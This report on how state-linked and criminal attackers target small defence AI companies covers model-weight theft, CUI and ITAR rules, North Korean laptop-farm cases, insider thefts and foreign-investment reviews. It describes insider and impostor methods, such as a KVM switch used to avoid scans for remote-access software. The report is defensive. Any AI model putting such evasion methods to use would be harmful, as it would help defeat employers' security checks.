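# Foreign and criminal attacks on small defence AI companies, and how such companies can protect confidential data

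## Small defence AI companies, their secrets and their attackers

A small defence AI company is a firm of up to about 50 people that builds artificial intelligence for military customers, or for products with both military and civilian uses. Its software might recognise objects in drone video, steer an aircraft when satellite navigation fails or sort radio signals. Like other technology startups, most of these firms rent computing from cloud providers, rely on investors' money until sales cover their costs, and assign nearly all their staff to the product. Few employ anyone whose main job is security.

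Some of the attackers who seek small defence AI companies' secrets are state-linked, meaning hacking groups or agents that work for a government, or that a government directs or tolerates. Others want money. An attack may come over the internet, or through a bribed employee, a job applicant with a false name or an investor who asks to see too much. A company of this size seldom knows which kind of attacker it faces, and it has to decide what to protect before it finds out.

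### An example company and what it holds

The example company is an invented firm with 25 employees, $4 million in yearly revenue and one product, software that recognises vehicles in drone video. It works in the United States and sells to the US Army through a larger contractor, which builds the drone. No employee works on security full time. The engineer who set up the first laptops still manages the user accounts when there is time.

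A small defence AI company's main asset is the file containing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without gathering the video, labelling it or spending months on training. If the model is small enough to run on a drone, the file will probably fit on the cheapest memory stick. A competitor would use the copy to save money. A foreign army could test the copy against its own vehicles on a range, changing their camouflage netting and paint until the model no longer detected them, and then make the same changes to the rest of its fleet.

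The company's source code trains the model and connects it to the drone. Its algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind the model, such as which training method worked at dusk and which one failed after a summer of work. This knowledge is partly in documents and partly in people's heads.

Much of the rest belongs to others. The Army has supplied drone video marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that the company must protect. The larger contractor has sent drawings of the drone's camera, which are technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. The company also keeps staff records, with home addresses, bank details and copies of passports, and it has passwords and digital credentials for a network where the customer tests each new version.

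| What the company holds | Who would want it | If someone copies or publishes it | If someone alters it | If the company loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign armed forces, competitors | Rivals run the model for nothing; opponents learn to hide from it | The model misses chosen vehicles or reports false ones | Months of retraining |
| Source code | Competitors, intelligence services | Attackers search it for flaws and forgotten passwords | Malicious code reaches the customer in the next update | Work stops until someone restores a backup |
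| Algorithmic insights | Competitors, states building their own version | The company's lead shrinks, often with no trace of a theft | Engineers build on false test results | The knowledge leaves with the person who had it |
| Drone video (CUI) | Intelligence services | Outsiders see what the Army watches and how well its cameras work | False labels spoil the next model | An awkward request for a second copy |
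| ITAR technical data | Foreign arms makers, intelligence services | Others copy the camera or learn to blind it; the company may face an export case | The software misreads the camera | Delay while the contractor sends it again |
| Staff records | Criminals, intelligence recruiters, activists | Fraud, threats, approaches to named engineers | Salaries go to a thief's account | Late pay |
| Keys to the test network | Anyone whose real target is the customer | A way into the customer's systems | The company loses access while the intruder keeps it | Testing stops until the customer issues new keys |

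Alteration gets less attention than theft, but a German case from the autumn of 2026 suggests that it deserves more. Unknown attackers got into the network of Quantum Systems, a Munich drone maker much larger than the example company, and placed malware in an update for Qbase, the program operators use to plan flights of its Vector reconnaissance drone. The German army stopped flying the company's drones for a time, according to *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı*, a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı that draws on the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Ukraine also uses Qbase, according to Udinmwen's *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (2026). A company spokesman said that the firm had quickly contained the threat and that operators were not at risk (Federalna, *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova*, 2026).

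An army grounded a fleet over an attack that, according to the maker, endangered no user. The example company sends its customer new versions by a similar route. If the Army stopped using and paying for the software for a month, the company would lose about $330,000 and still have to pay 25 salaries.

### Which of these secrets the law protects

US rules sort sensitive information by where it came from and what it concerns. Its value to a thief hardly enters into it.

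Classified information is the highest category, and an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act requires agencies to mark and guard it. It has three grades, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. According to *What Is CUI?*, a guide by the consultancy Petronella Tech, a company needs clearances for its premises and staff, and accredited computers, before it may handle classified information. The example company holds no classified information.

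The next category is CUI, which the National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. Federal contract information, a much larger body of everyday material, ranks below CUI. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses that term for any information not meant for the public that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract. The term would cover a delivery schedule but not simple payment details.

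The company's own work is harder to classify. The National Archives excludes from CUI any information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was created on its behalf. Weights that the example company trained on purchased video before its first contract are therefore not CUI, although they may be what a foreign army wants most. The status of weights it has since retrained on the Army's video is less clear. The standard Pentagon contract clause, as Purdue University reproduces it, also covers controlled technical information that the contractor collects or develops in support of the contract, but none of these definitions mentions model weights. Official markings may not settle the question, since contractors have complained to the Pentagon that officials mark CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry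 feedback* (2026). A careful company would ask its customer in writing how to treat a retrained model, and guard the weights as CUI until it got an answer.

ITAR can also apply to the same files. Its definition of technical data, in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, covers information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defence article, meaning an item on the US Munitions List. This includes drawings, photographs and instructions, as well as software directly related to such an item. It excludes general scientific principles, public-domain information and basic marketing descriptions. Nothing on the list may leave the US without a licence or an exemption, and a larger product that contains a listed part is under the same control, according to Stony Brook University's guidance for its researchers.

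The export rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, treats any release of technical data to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. If an engineer in Boston shares the camera drawings on a video call with a colleague in Denver who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, that counts as an export to India.

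NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out how companies must protect CUI. The Pentagon enforces its second revision, which has 110 requirements. They range from staff training and two-factor login to risk monitoring, and contractors that handle CUI have had to follow the standard since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The standard covers the systems that hold the information. For AI, the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* also lists security priorities for both the model and the computers it runs on.

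The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors do what these rules demand. It has three levels.

- Level 1 is for companies that hold only federal contract information. They must meet 15 basic requirements, all of them, and assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 is for companies that hold CUI, and brings in the full 110. A company may pass with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days. It assesses itself every three years and confirms each year that it still complies. Many companies would also have needed a visit from an outside assessor, an accredited private organisation, had the Pentagon not suspended that step in July 2026.
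- Level 3 is for work on high-priority programmes that face skilled attackers. It adds further controls, and government staff carry out the assessment.

The example company needs Level 2 because it keeps the Army's video and the contractor's drawings. If it could do its work without keeping either, it would have to meet only 15 requirements instead of 110, so refusing such files may be its cheapest security measure.

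British companies face loosely similar rules under different names. The UK government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and the marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is roughly equivalent to CUI. Staff who handle classified material need national security vetting. The UK Strategic Export Control Lists correspond to the Munitions List and also cover software and technical knowledge passed on without a physical shipment. Defence Standard 05-138, which has levels 0 to 3, is the closest equivalent to NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC combined. Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, resembles CMMC Level 1.

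### Who attacks, and what they are after

An intelligence service usually wants to copy a company's data without being noticed, because a company that notices will change its passwords and perhaps its designs. *Secure Innovation* is a booklet for startup founders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It gives three reasons why states steal technology: to catch up, to repress their own people and to gain a military advantage. With small changes, software that detects vehicles from the air could serve any of these purposes.

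Attackers can get confidential data through people as well as by hacking. According to NPSA and NCSC, in December 2020 the Netherlands expelled two alleged Russian intelligence officers who had reportedly built a network of people with experience in Dutch science and technology. The officers were mainly interested in technologies with both military and civilian applications, which many small defence AI companies sell.

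Governments also hire contractors to hack for them. *Inside Chinese hacking company's culture of influence, alcohol and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024) describes one such contractor, the private Chinese firm I-Soon. It also cites Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, who said that China's hackers outnumbered the bureau's cybersecurity staff by at least 50 to one. Because a hacking firm has to win customers, it may well steal whatever it can reach and look for a government buyer afterwards, so a startup gains little safety from being unknown to foreign governments.

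Some attackers pose as other companies in the industry. A group known as GhostShell has targeted Ukraine's drone supply chain since February 2026 by posing as a maker of interceptor drones, according to *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал.

Criminals mostly do not care what a company makes. They lock its files and demand money, threaten to publish what they took, or sell their access to someone else. The example company's model weights matter to them only because the company would pay to get them back. They too will recruit insiders when hacking is slow. In 2020, criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malware at a company factory, planning to copy data and demand a ransom. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested a Russian national.

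Politically motivated hackers want publicity. If they object to a war, or to weapons that use AI, a list of the company's engineers or one embarrassing email may be more useful to them than the company's model. Some prefer disruption and will be satisfied with knocking the company offline on the day of a demonstration.

A competitor may steal a company's technology to gain a lead without years of work. NPSA and NCSC cite the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel, which recruited an employee of a US company to secretly copy the source code of that company's turbine control system. The US company lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, though it was far bigger than a small defence AI company and in a different industry.

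Sinovel needed an insider. A dishonest insider already has a login and may work for any of these other attackers or for none of them. The motive may be money, revenge or a better start in the next job. Some insiders are dishonest from the start, like the North Koreans who have taken remote jobs at US companies under false identities.

A company under attack will find it hard to tell which kind of attacker it faces. Germany's military counter-intelligence service, its domestic intelligence service and its federal office for information security were investigating the Quantum Systems attack in November 2026, and Federalna reported that neither the attackers' identity nor their motive was yet known. A firm of 25 people will not identify its attackers any better on its own. It can still plan around what an intruder would do with each asset, and preventing data from being secretly copied takes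 different defences from preventing a server from being locked.

### What sets a small company apart

Large arms makers face all the same attackers as small companies, but they have security departments. Most of what distinguishes a small company follows from not having one. NPSA and NCSC acknowledge that a small company with limited resources cannot protect everything against every threat. In the example company, an engineer with a product deadline has to choose what to protect first.

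These companies also control their equipment less tightly. People read work email on their own phones and take their laptops home. The office may share its internet connection with the building's other tenants, in which case the British booklet advises the company to work out which part of the network it controls and put a firewall around that part.

If the example company uses 15 cloud services, for code, files, chat, payroll, model training and so on, and everyone has a login to each, it has 375 accounts. Somebody has to close 15 of them whenever a person leaves, and an attacker can use any that are missed. AI assistants add a newer risk, because an engineer who pastes a document into a public chatbot has given it to another company. The JAG Reporter, a US Air Force legal journal, warns military lawyers of this risk and notes that Pentagon staff may handle CUI only on government or approved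 contractor systems. *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice from ISOO, the National Archives' oversight office, addresses the same problem and distinguishes closed AI systems, which do not adapt to new outside data, from more open designs. A startup that picks its tools for convenience probably hasn't checked which kind it is using.

Startups hire fast and often remotely, so a new engineer can have access to the code before anyone has met them in person. In a team of five, people vouch for one another, but NPSA and NCSC point out that this stops working as a company grows. They recommend checking the identity, employment history and references of everyone who will have access to critical assets, including contractors. Under ITAR, a careless hire is also a legal problem, because giving someone access to technical drawings may count as an export.

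Dependence on outside capital gives attackers another way to reach a company's secrets. An investor considering buying shares expects to see the technology, and a company with four months of cash left is in a poor position to refuse. British guidance advises companies to check prospective investors early, because their first partners may affect who will do business with them later.

Finally, CSIS observes that even small suppliers may hold critical data or connect to larger defence networks, so a weakness at one company creates risk along the supply chain. An attacker who finds the drone maker's own network too well guarded would naturally try the example company's test keys next. Some contractors have responded to this risk by demanding Level 2 from small suppliers whose work does not currently involve CUI. CSIS sees this as a kind of insurance for the contractor, though the supplier bears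 the cost.

One advantage of being small is that a company can quickly list what it needs to protect. The example company's valuables fit in a table of seven rows, and its founders could go through them in an afternoon. A contractor with 50,000 employees might need a year to draw up its own list.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

Few public records name companies like this one. Victims have good reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement alarms customers and investors and may show the attacker how much the company has worked out. Those that do speak disclose little. Hollingworth's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* reports that CubePilot, an Australian maker of electronics and embedded software for drones, told its customers on LinkedIn that it was investigating a "security incident" and had taken a business portal offline. CubePilot disclosed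 more than most firms do, but not who broke in or what they took. The Quantum Systems attack became public about two weeks after the company detected it, and only because *Der Spiegel* had sources in the security services.

Official sources provide little public information about attacks on small defence AI companies. Pentagon contractors must report cyber incidents that affect covered information, but the government does not publish the individual reports. US prosecutors commonly refer to victims by labels such as "Company A". Statistics group companies by size or industry, so a 25-person AI firm with an Army contract may be counted under software, defence or small business. Surveys cannot capture intrusions that companies never detect, and a company that does not monitor its systems may honestly answer that it has had no breaches.

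Most of the available evidence therefore comes from related organisations, such as drone makers, ordinary defence suppliers and big AI laboratories. The attack methods they face are probably much the same, because a startup uses the same email, cloud services and login pages as everybody else. Their breach rates and costs are a poor guide, however. The average cost of a breach at a large manufacturer, for example, is almost no help in estimating the damage to a firm that could lose its only customer in a month.

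## Court cases of infiltration and insider theft

Criminal prosecutions give the fullest public accounts of how impostors and employees have taken defence and AI technology. Prosecutors have to set out dates, sums and methods, which the defendant then admits or a court tests. But thefts that nobody notices never reach court, and cases tend to get there years after the theft. Most of the detailed files come from the United States, and they often don't name the victim, so readers have to guess the company's size.

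### Three false engineers at one contractor

The victim most like the example company is a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In a June 2025 indictment, the Justice Department (2025) calls it Company C and gives no headcount. Between January and April 2024, the company employed three remote software engineers who used stolen names. All three were part of a scheme to earn money for North Korea, and at least one downloaded files marked as ITAR-controlled.

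Kejia Wang, a US citizen in New Jersey, managed the American side of the scheme. In 2021 a Chinese national who ran an IT company based in North Korea told him to set up a US company through which the IT company's employees could get remote jobs. Kejia Wang registered one firm, Hopana Tech, at his home address and later added a second. Zhenxing Wang, also of New Jersey, registered a third. These shell companies had no staff or customers. They made the workers appear to work for a US software company, and the employers paid millions of dollars into their accounts.

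To find identities, the group then opened accounts with two online background-check services and used one to look up more than 700 Americans. Forgers combined a real person's details with a worker's photograph on driving licences, passports and Social Security cards. An employer who ran a background check on one of these names would therefore have received a real American's record.

Two of the workers applied to Company C on 7 December 2023. One used the name "Lan Duc N.", which the group had used for ten months at a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts. A third applied in January.

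| Stolen identity | Applied | Hired | Claimed home | Where the laptop went | Wages paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan Duc N. | 7 December 2023 | 9 January 2024 | California | New Jersey | $33,757 |
| William D. | 7 December 2023 | 25 January 2024 | Georgia | New York | $26,278 |
| Christopher M. | 21 January 2024 | 21 February 2024 | Georgia | California | $17,038 |

Each man sent copies of a driving licence and a Social Security card, and emailed the federal form on which new employees swear that they are allowed to work in the United States. Each then asked Company C to post his laptop to an address belonging to one of the scheme's American helpers.

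The helpers kept the laptops running in their homes, an arrangement known as a laptop farm. Each laptop connected from a US house, so the employee seemed to be working there. The helpers earned modest fees. One Californian received $18,715 in 22 payments over about a year, most with notes such as "CA laptops". Another helper was on active duty in the US military and held a Secret clearance.

On 19 January, ten days after "Lan Duc N." joined, Zhenxing Wang logged in to the laptop and installed two remote desktop programs, which let someone elsewhere see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse. From about that day until 2 April, a worker overseas used the laptop to download technical data from Company C's servers, including the ITAR files. The ITAR files were "clearly marked as such", according to *United States of America v. Kejia Wang*, the Justice Department's charging document for Kejia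 Wang's guilty plea.

The group handled the laptop for "Christopher M." more cautiously. Kejia Wang told the host not to install remote software at first, and on 12 March to attach a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch instead. The device plugs into a laptop much as a monitor and keyboard would, and carries the screen image and keystrokes over the internet. It needs no software on the laptop, so a scan for remote-control programs may miss it.

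On 30 March the host installed remote access software after all. Company C fired "Christopher M." four days later, and the wages of all three men stopped at about the same time. The company may have discovered the scheme through the software, but prosecutors do not explain how it found out.

Company C had paid about $77,000 in wages. Prosecutors put its losses at about $106,200, including legal fees and the cost of cleaning up its network and devices. That figure, which excludes the value of the files, would be roughly ten days' revenue for the example company.

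Company C was one of more than 100 companies where the group got jobs from about 2021 to October 2024, using the identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme raised more than $5 million for the North Korean government and caused at least $3 million in damage. In April 2026 a federal judge in Boston sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months. Eight other defendants are still at large.

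Both men pleaded guilty, but the document behind Kejia Wang's plea covers only "Lan Duc N." at Company C. The details about the other two engineers come from the indictment and have not been tested at trial. The two documents also differ on some figures, such as the wages of one worker at another company, which are $58,168 in one and $31,365 in the other.

Comparing addresses would have been the easiest way to catch the scheme. All three laptops went to a state other than the one where the employee claimed to live, and one phone call about "Lan Duc N." might have stopped the theft before the laptop left the building. Handing over laptops in person would have been better, since the group would have had to produce somebody who matched the photograph. Blocking unapproved software would have stopped the installation on 19 January, but not the use of a KVM switch. Company C, whose new engineer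 seems to have accessed ITAR files within a fortnight of joining, could also have withheld those files from anyone no colleague had met.

### Wages or secrets

How much a small defence AI company should worry about being singled out depends partly on whether the group chose Company C for its technology or just as another employer with remote jobs to fill.

Most of the evidence suggests that the scheme's aim was to earn wages. Prosecutors said the conspiracy's purpose was to get the workers jobs and generate revenue, and they charged nobody with espionage or illegal arms exports. The other employers that the indictment describes in detail are a software developer, the semiconductor distributor and an online media company. In a sentencing memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Feds Want 96 Months for Man Behind North Korean IT Worker Scheme* (2026), prosecutors listed the money for North Korea before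 the access to company networks.

Other groups seem to work the same way. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the leader of a team in Russia whose job was to make sure North Korean IT workers met their earnings targets. Another ring earned more than $3 million from about 70 US companies, including firms in health care, retail and manufacturing, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

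Some evidence does suggest that the group targeted defence companies deliberately. The indictment lists "cleared defense contractors" (firms approved for classified work) among the employers where the group looked for jobs. The presence of three impostors at one AI contractor within seven weeks also looks deliberate. But the group seems to have done much the same at the online media company, which sent parcels to the group's helpers under at least two stolen names. The group may have tried the AI contractor again just because one impostor had already got in.

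In an earlier case, two overseas workers tried to get contractor jobs at Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, according to Nextgov's *North Korean IT workers tried getting jobs in government agencies* (2024). Such jobs could provide access to government information as well as a salary.

The downloads do not settle the matter either. Software engineers copy files from company servers every day, and in this case all the access was unauthorised because the employee was an impostor. Prosecutors have not published a list of the files, explained whether "Lan Duc N." needed them for his work, or reported where they went. If he had searched projects unrelated to his job, that would suggest that somebody had asked for the material, but the public documents contain no such detail.

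Most likely, the group wanted salaries, found a defence contractor that would pay three of them, and took the files because it had access to them. Even an opportunistic theft should worry the contractor, because North Korea wants military technology. SecurityWeek reports that its hackers took more than 30 gigabytes from one US defence contractor. The wage earners may also work for the people who build the weapons. *US hits senior North Korean officials with sanctions, $3 million bounties*, published by The Record, reports that the company behind one IT-worker scheme is allegedly a front for the department that oversees North Korea's nuclear programme. If so, a worker who took the job for the salary would also know where to offer stolen sensor drawings.

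### Genuine papers and borrowed faces

A company in Ventura, California, did much better in 2025, when it was hiring a software engineer for a generative AI project for part of the US military. The successful applicant was using the identity of John Kurrle, a 62-year-old in Virginia who worked for a defence contractor, had a top secret clearance and had agreed to lend his name. The company posted a laptop to Kurrle's house, then held a video call to confirm that its new employee was eligible to work. The person on the call did not match Kurrle's age or appearance.

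The company dismissed the impostor before he had done any work on the military contract, but it had already paid him almost $2,200 for 32 hours of induction. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Kurrle's partners made at least 88 job applications in his name and received nine offers. Their longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. If the Ventura company had held the call before sending the laptop, it would also have avoided paying for the induction.

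The case is better evidence of targeting than anything in the Company C file, because the group had a real clearance to offer and often applied to government contractors. Kapko writes that North Korea seeks jobs with intelligence value and concentrates on contractors because they are easier to get into. But the nine offers carried salaries of $120,000 to $190,000, and the money alone could explain the applications. Kurrle has admitted the fraud but says he did not know about the link to North Korea.

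The video call worked because the impostor looked nothing like Kurrle. It would not have caught a man named Vong, who, according to the Justice Department, showed his own Maryland driving licence and US passport in an online interview with the chief executive of a Virginia company in March 2023. The company hired him and put him on a Federal Aviation Administration contract for software that agencies use to manage sensitive information about national defence. Vong had no degree or experience in developing software. He installed remote-access software on his work laptop so that somebody else could do the work.

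A call to the university that Vong claimed to have attended would probably have exposed the deception. A short, supervised programming test in the company's office might also have exposed it.

Checks by an outside firm can fail in a similar way. In another case, two American helpers, one of them an active-duty soldier, took drug tests on behalf of overseas workers, according to a Justice Department announcement of their guilty pleas. The laboratory therefore did not test the people who would be doing the jobs.

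Personal recommendations have also let impostors in. Justice Department prosecutors allege that a Serbian virtual-currency company hired a North Korean under a false name and then, on his recommendation, hired another member of his team. They say the first man later stole about $175,000 in virtual currency from the company. If a good engineer recommended a friend, the example company might well skip a check or two to get him started.

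### Employees who copied what they worked on

Linwei Ding joined Google under his own name as a software engineer in May 2019 and had legitimate access to its network. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. He took algorithmic insights and machine designs, but the published accounts do not mention model weights.

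While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, describes him pitching the business from a stage in Beijing in November 2023. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

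A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding did not apply to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai city government until the end of 2023, months after the uploads. The judge considered the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

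On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) reports that he was also fined $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, two of that firm's funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

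Prosecutors, the jury and the judge agreed that Ding took the files but disagreed about whom he took them for. A founder who finds that an engineer has copied the company's code is unlikely to settle that question, and would be wise to leave the motive to investigators and concentrate on what was taken.

Google had about 11 months to catch Ding while he was uploading the files. The obvious check is an alert on large transfers to personal accounts. If a small company keeps its files with the same cloud provider that its staff use at home, the alert has to check which account receives the data, because the provider's name alone doesn't distinguish a personal account from the company's. Requiring staff to declare outside work might also have helped, if Ding had been honest about it. Anyone who looked could have seen his pitch in Beijing, but he had already uploaded the files by then.

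Chenguang Gong's four-week theft from a research and development company near Los Angeles is the case most like what a small defence AI company might suffer from its own staff. Gong joined the company in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for its infrared sensors, some of which help satellites detect missile launches while others warn military aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. Between 30 March and 26 April, when the company dismissed him, he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices. He moved more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a major competitor, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

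Gong copied an average of nearly 130 files a day, even though many carried markings such as "EXPORT CONTROLLED". Such markings had not stopped the download at Company C either. A setting that prevents work laptops from writing to personal storage devices would have stopped this copying. Without it, an alert after the first few hundred files could have caught him within days. Cutting off his access when he accepted the other job would have protected about half of the files, but that depended on him telling someone about the job.

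A background check might not have revealed Gong's applications to Chinese government talent programmes, because a small company checking his references would have had no obvious way to see them. Investigators found that he had applied repeatedly between about 2014 and 2022, while working for several US technology companies. In a 2020 application, he proposed to develop sensors for military night-vision goggles, and his video included the model number of a sensor made by a former employer.

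Prosecutors argued that Gong had spent years stealing American technology to benefit China's military. He pleaded guilty only to one count of stealing trade secrets, so the plea does not establish that he was working for China. In November 2025, 31 months after he copied the last file, he was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors valued the company's secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the judge ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution.

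## Government reviews of foreign investment and research ties

Britain and the United States review foreign investment in companies with sensitive technology because an investor can openly ask for some of the material that Chenguang Gong had to copy from his employer in secret. Both governments publish yearly figures, but these mostly cover deals far larger than a startup would make.

### Ways in that need no hacking

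Suppose a foreign fund offers the example company $3 million for 10% of its shares. Before paying, the fund will carry out due diligence, the checks an investor makes on a business. It will want to see contracts and test results and talk to the engineers, and it will keep whatever it learns even if it decides not to invest. If it does invest, it will probably ask for information rights, which entitle it to regular reports, and perhaps a seat on the board.

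| Route | What the outsider gains | What the example company might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Due-diligence requests | Documents, demonstrations and interviews before any money arrives | How well the model works at dusk, and which vehicles it misses |
| Minority stake with information rights | Regular accounts and plans | How much cash is left, and which drone comes next |
| Board seat | Confidential papers and a vote | Unsolved faults, and a say in hiring and sales |
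| Joint venture | Working technology and people to explain it | Source code, model weights and training for the partner's engineers |
| Research partnership | Shared data and unpublished results | Algorithmic insights, perhaps years before they reach a product |
| Purchase of a failing company | Nearly everything, at a low price | Weights, code, old laptops and engineers in need of a job |

ITAR would normally keep the drone camera drawings from the fund, whatever its contract said, but might not protect the model weights.

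Smiths (Harlow), a British precision engineering firm, agreed an £8 million deal with China's Future Aerospace in October 2017. After receiving the first £3 million, it shared sensitive details and promised to train the Chinese company's engineers, according to NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors*. Future Aerospace later withdrew without paying the rest, citing trouble with approvals in China. Smiths reportedly lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its Chinese links. By February 2020 it was facing administration, a British insolvency procedure, and it accused Future Aerospace of stealing its intellectual property.

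NPSA takes this account from press reports, and it gives only one side of a commercial dispute. Whoever was at fault, Smiths had handed over sensitive details for less than 40% of the price.

Larger companies have also struggled to protect their technology in joint ventures. In 2004 China invited bids to build 200 high-speed trains, on condition that foreign bidders took a Chinese partner and transferred key technologies. Bombardier, Kawasaki, Siemens and Alstom all agreed. NPSA writes that within three years Chinese firms had allegedly begun making trains from the foreign designs, and that they now sell them abroad in breach of their licences. This suggests that a company of 25 people cannot rely on a licence to protect its technology in China.

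A research tie may start with just an invitation. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, allegedly paid a GE Aviation engineer $3,500 plus expenses to speak at a Chinese university. According to an earlier NPSA booklet for investors, Xu used a body that promoted science and technology as cover. He later asked the engineer about composite materials and requested a directory of the company's files. An engineer at a startup might be even more flattered by such an invitation.

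### British reviews

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the British government before completing certain purchases in 17 sensitive areas, including defence and AI. The duty generally begins when a buyer's shares or votes pass 25%, but officials can also review smaller stakes that bring real influence. They have 30 working days to clear a deal or "call it in" for a longer investigation. After investigating, they can clear the deal or issue a final order that sets conditions or blocks it.

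The figures for the year to March 2026 come from a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Those for the year before come mainly from the UK government's previous annual report, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025).

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
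| Share of call-ins linked to defence | 36% | 47% |
| Share of call-ins linked to AI | 21% | 7% |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Final orders linked to defence | 9 | 1 |
| Deals blocked or unwound | 1 | 1 |

A deal can count under several areas, and the figures do not separate small companies from large ones.

Defence accounted for 58% of notifications in 2025–26, or roughly 740 deals, and for about 28 call-ins. A defence deal therefore had about a 4% chance of a long investigation, slightly below the average for all deals. The fall in AI's share amounts to a drop of only about eight deals, from about twelve to four. Baker McKenzie sees such shifts as an early sign of changing government priorities, but with so few cases, they could just as easily reflect which companies happened to be for sale.

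The investor's country matters much more. Buyers linked to China made about 25 accepted notifications (2%) but featured in 18 call-ins (30%), while buyers linked to the UK made roughly 890 notifications and featured in 31 call-ins. Even so, officials ended about 14 investigations of Chinese-linked deals without restrictions and issued final orders on three, according to the percentages in Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), though one of the 14 may be a deal that the parties abandoned.

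The only deal Britain blocked that year involved Versarien, a small company in financial trouble that works with graphene, an ultra-thin carbon material. Versarien planned a joint venture with Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, a Chinese company founded only in 2024, to develop products for cars and batteries, according to *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds* (Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch, 2025).

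The order took effect on 20 August 2025. According to the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025), its purpose was to protect know-how with both civilian and military uses. It also covered assets that Versarien could use through its access to British universities and the rest of the graphene industry. A buyer may therefore want a small company partly for its research partners.

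The order records a minister's judgement that the transfer was risky. The government did not accuse the Chinese company of trying to steal anything, and it published no evidence that would let an outsider judge whether it was. The number of final orders is therefore a poor measure of attempted theft. Some orders concern deals between honest parties, and the count misses investors who learn enough from due diligence and never make an offer.

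### American reviews and research grants

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for the US government. Most filings are voluntary, but some are compulsory when the target makes or develops critical technologies, a legal category that includes everything on the US Munitions List. Compulsory filing can apply even to certain investments that do not give the investor control. If the example company's software counts as a defence article, the fund's 10% stake might need a filing.

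Companies can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice leads to a review of up to 45 days and sometimes an investigation of up to 45 more. In 2025, CFIUS handled 140 declarations and 207 notices, and investigated 114 of the notices. It adopted protective measures for 25 of them. Companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no remedy for its security concerns or they rejected its terms, and the president prohibited two.

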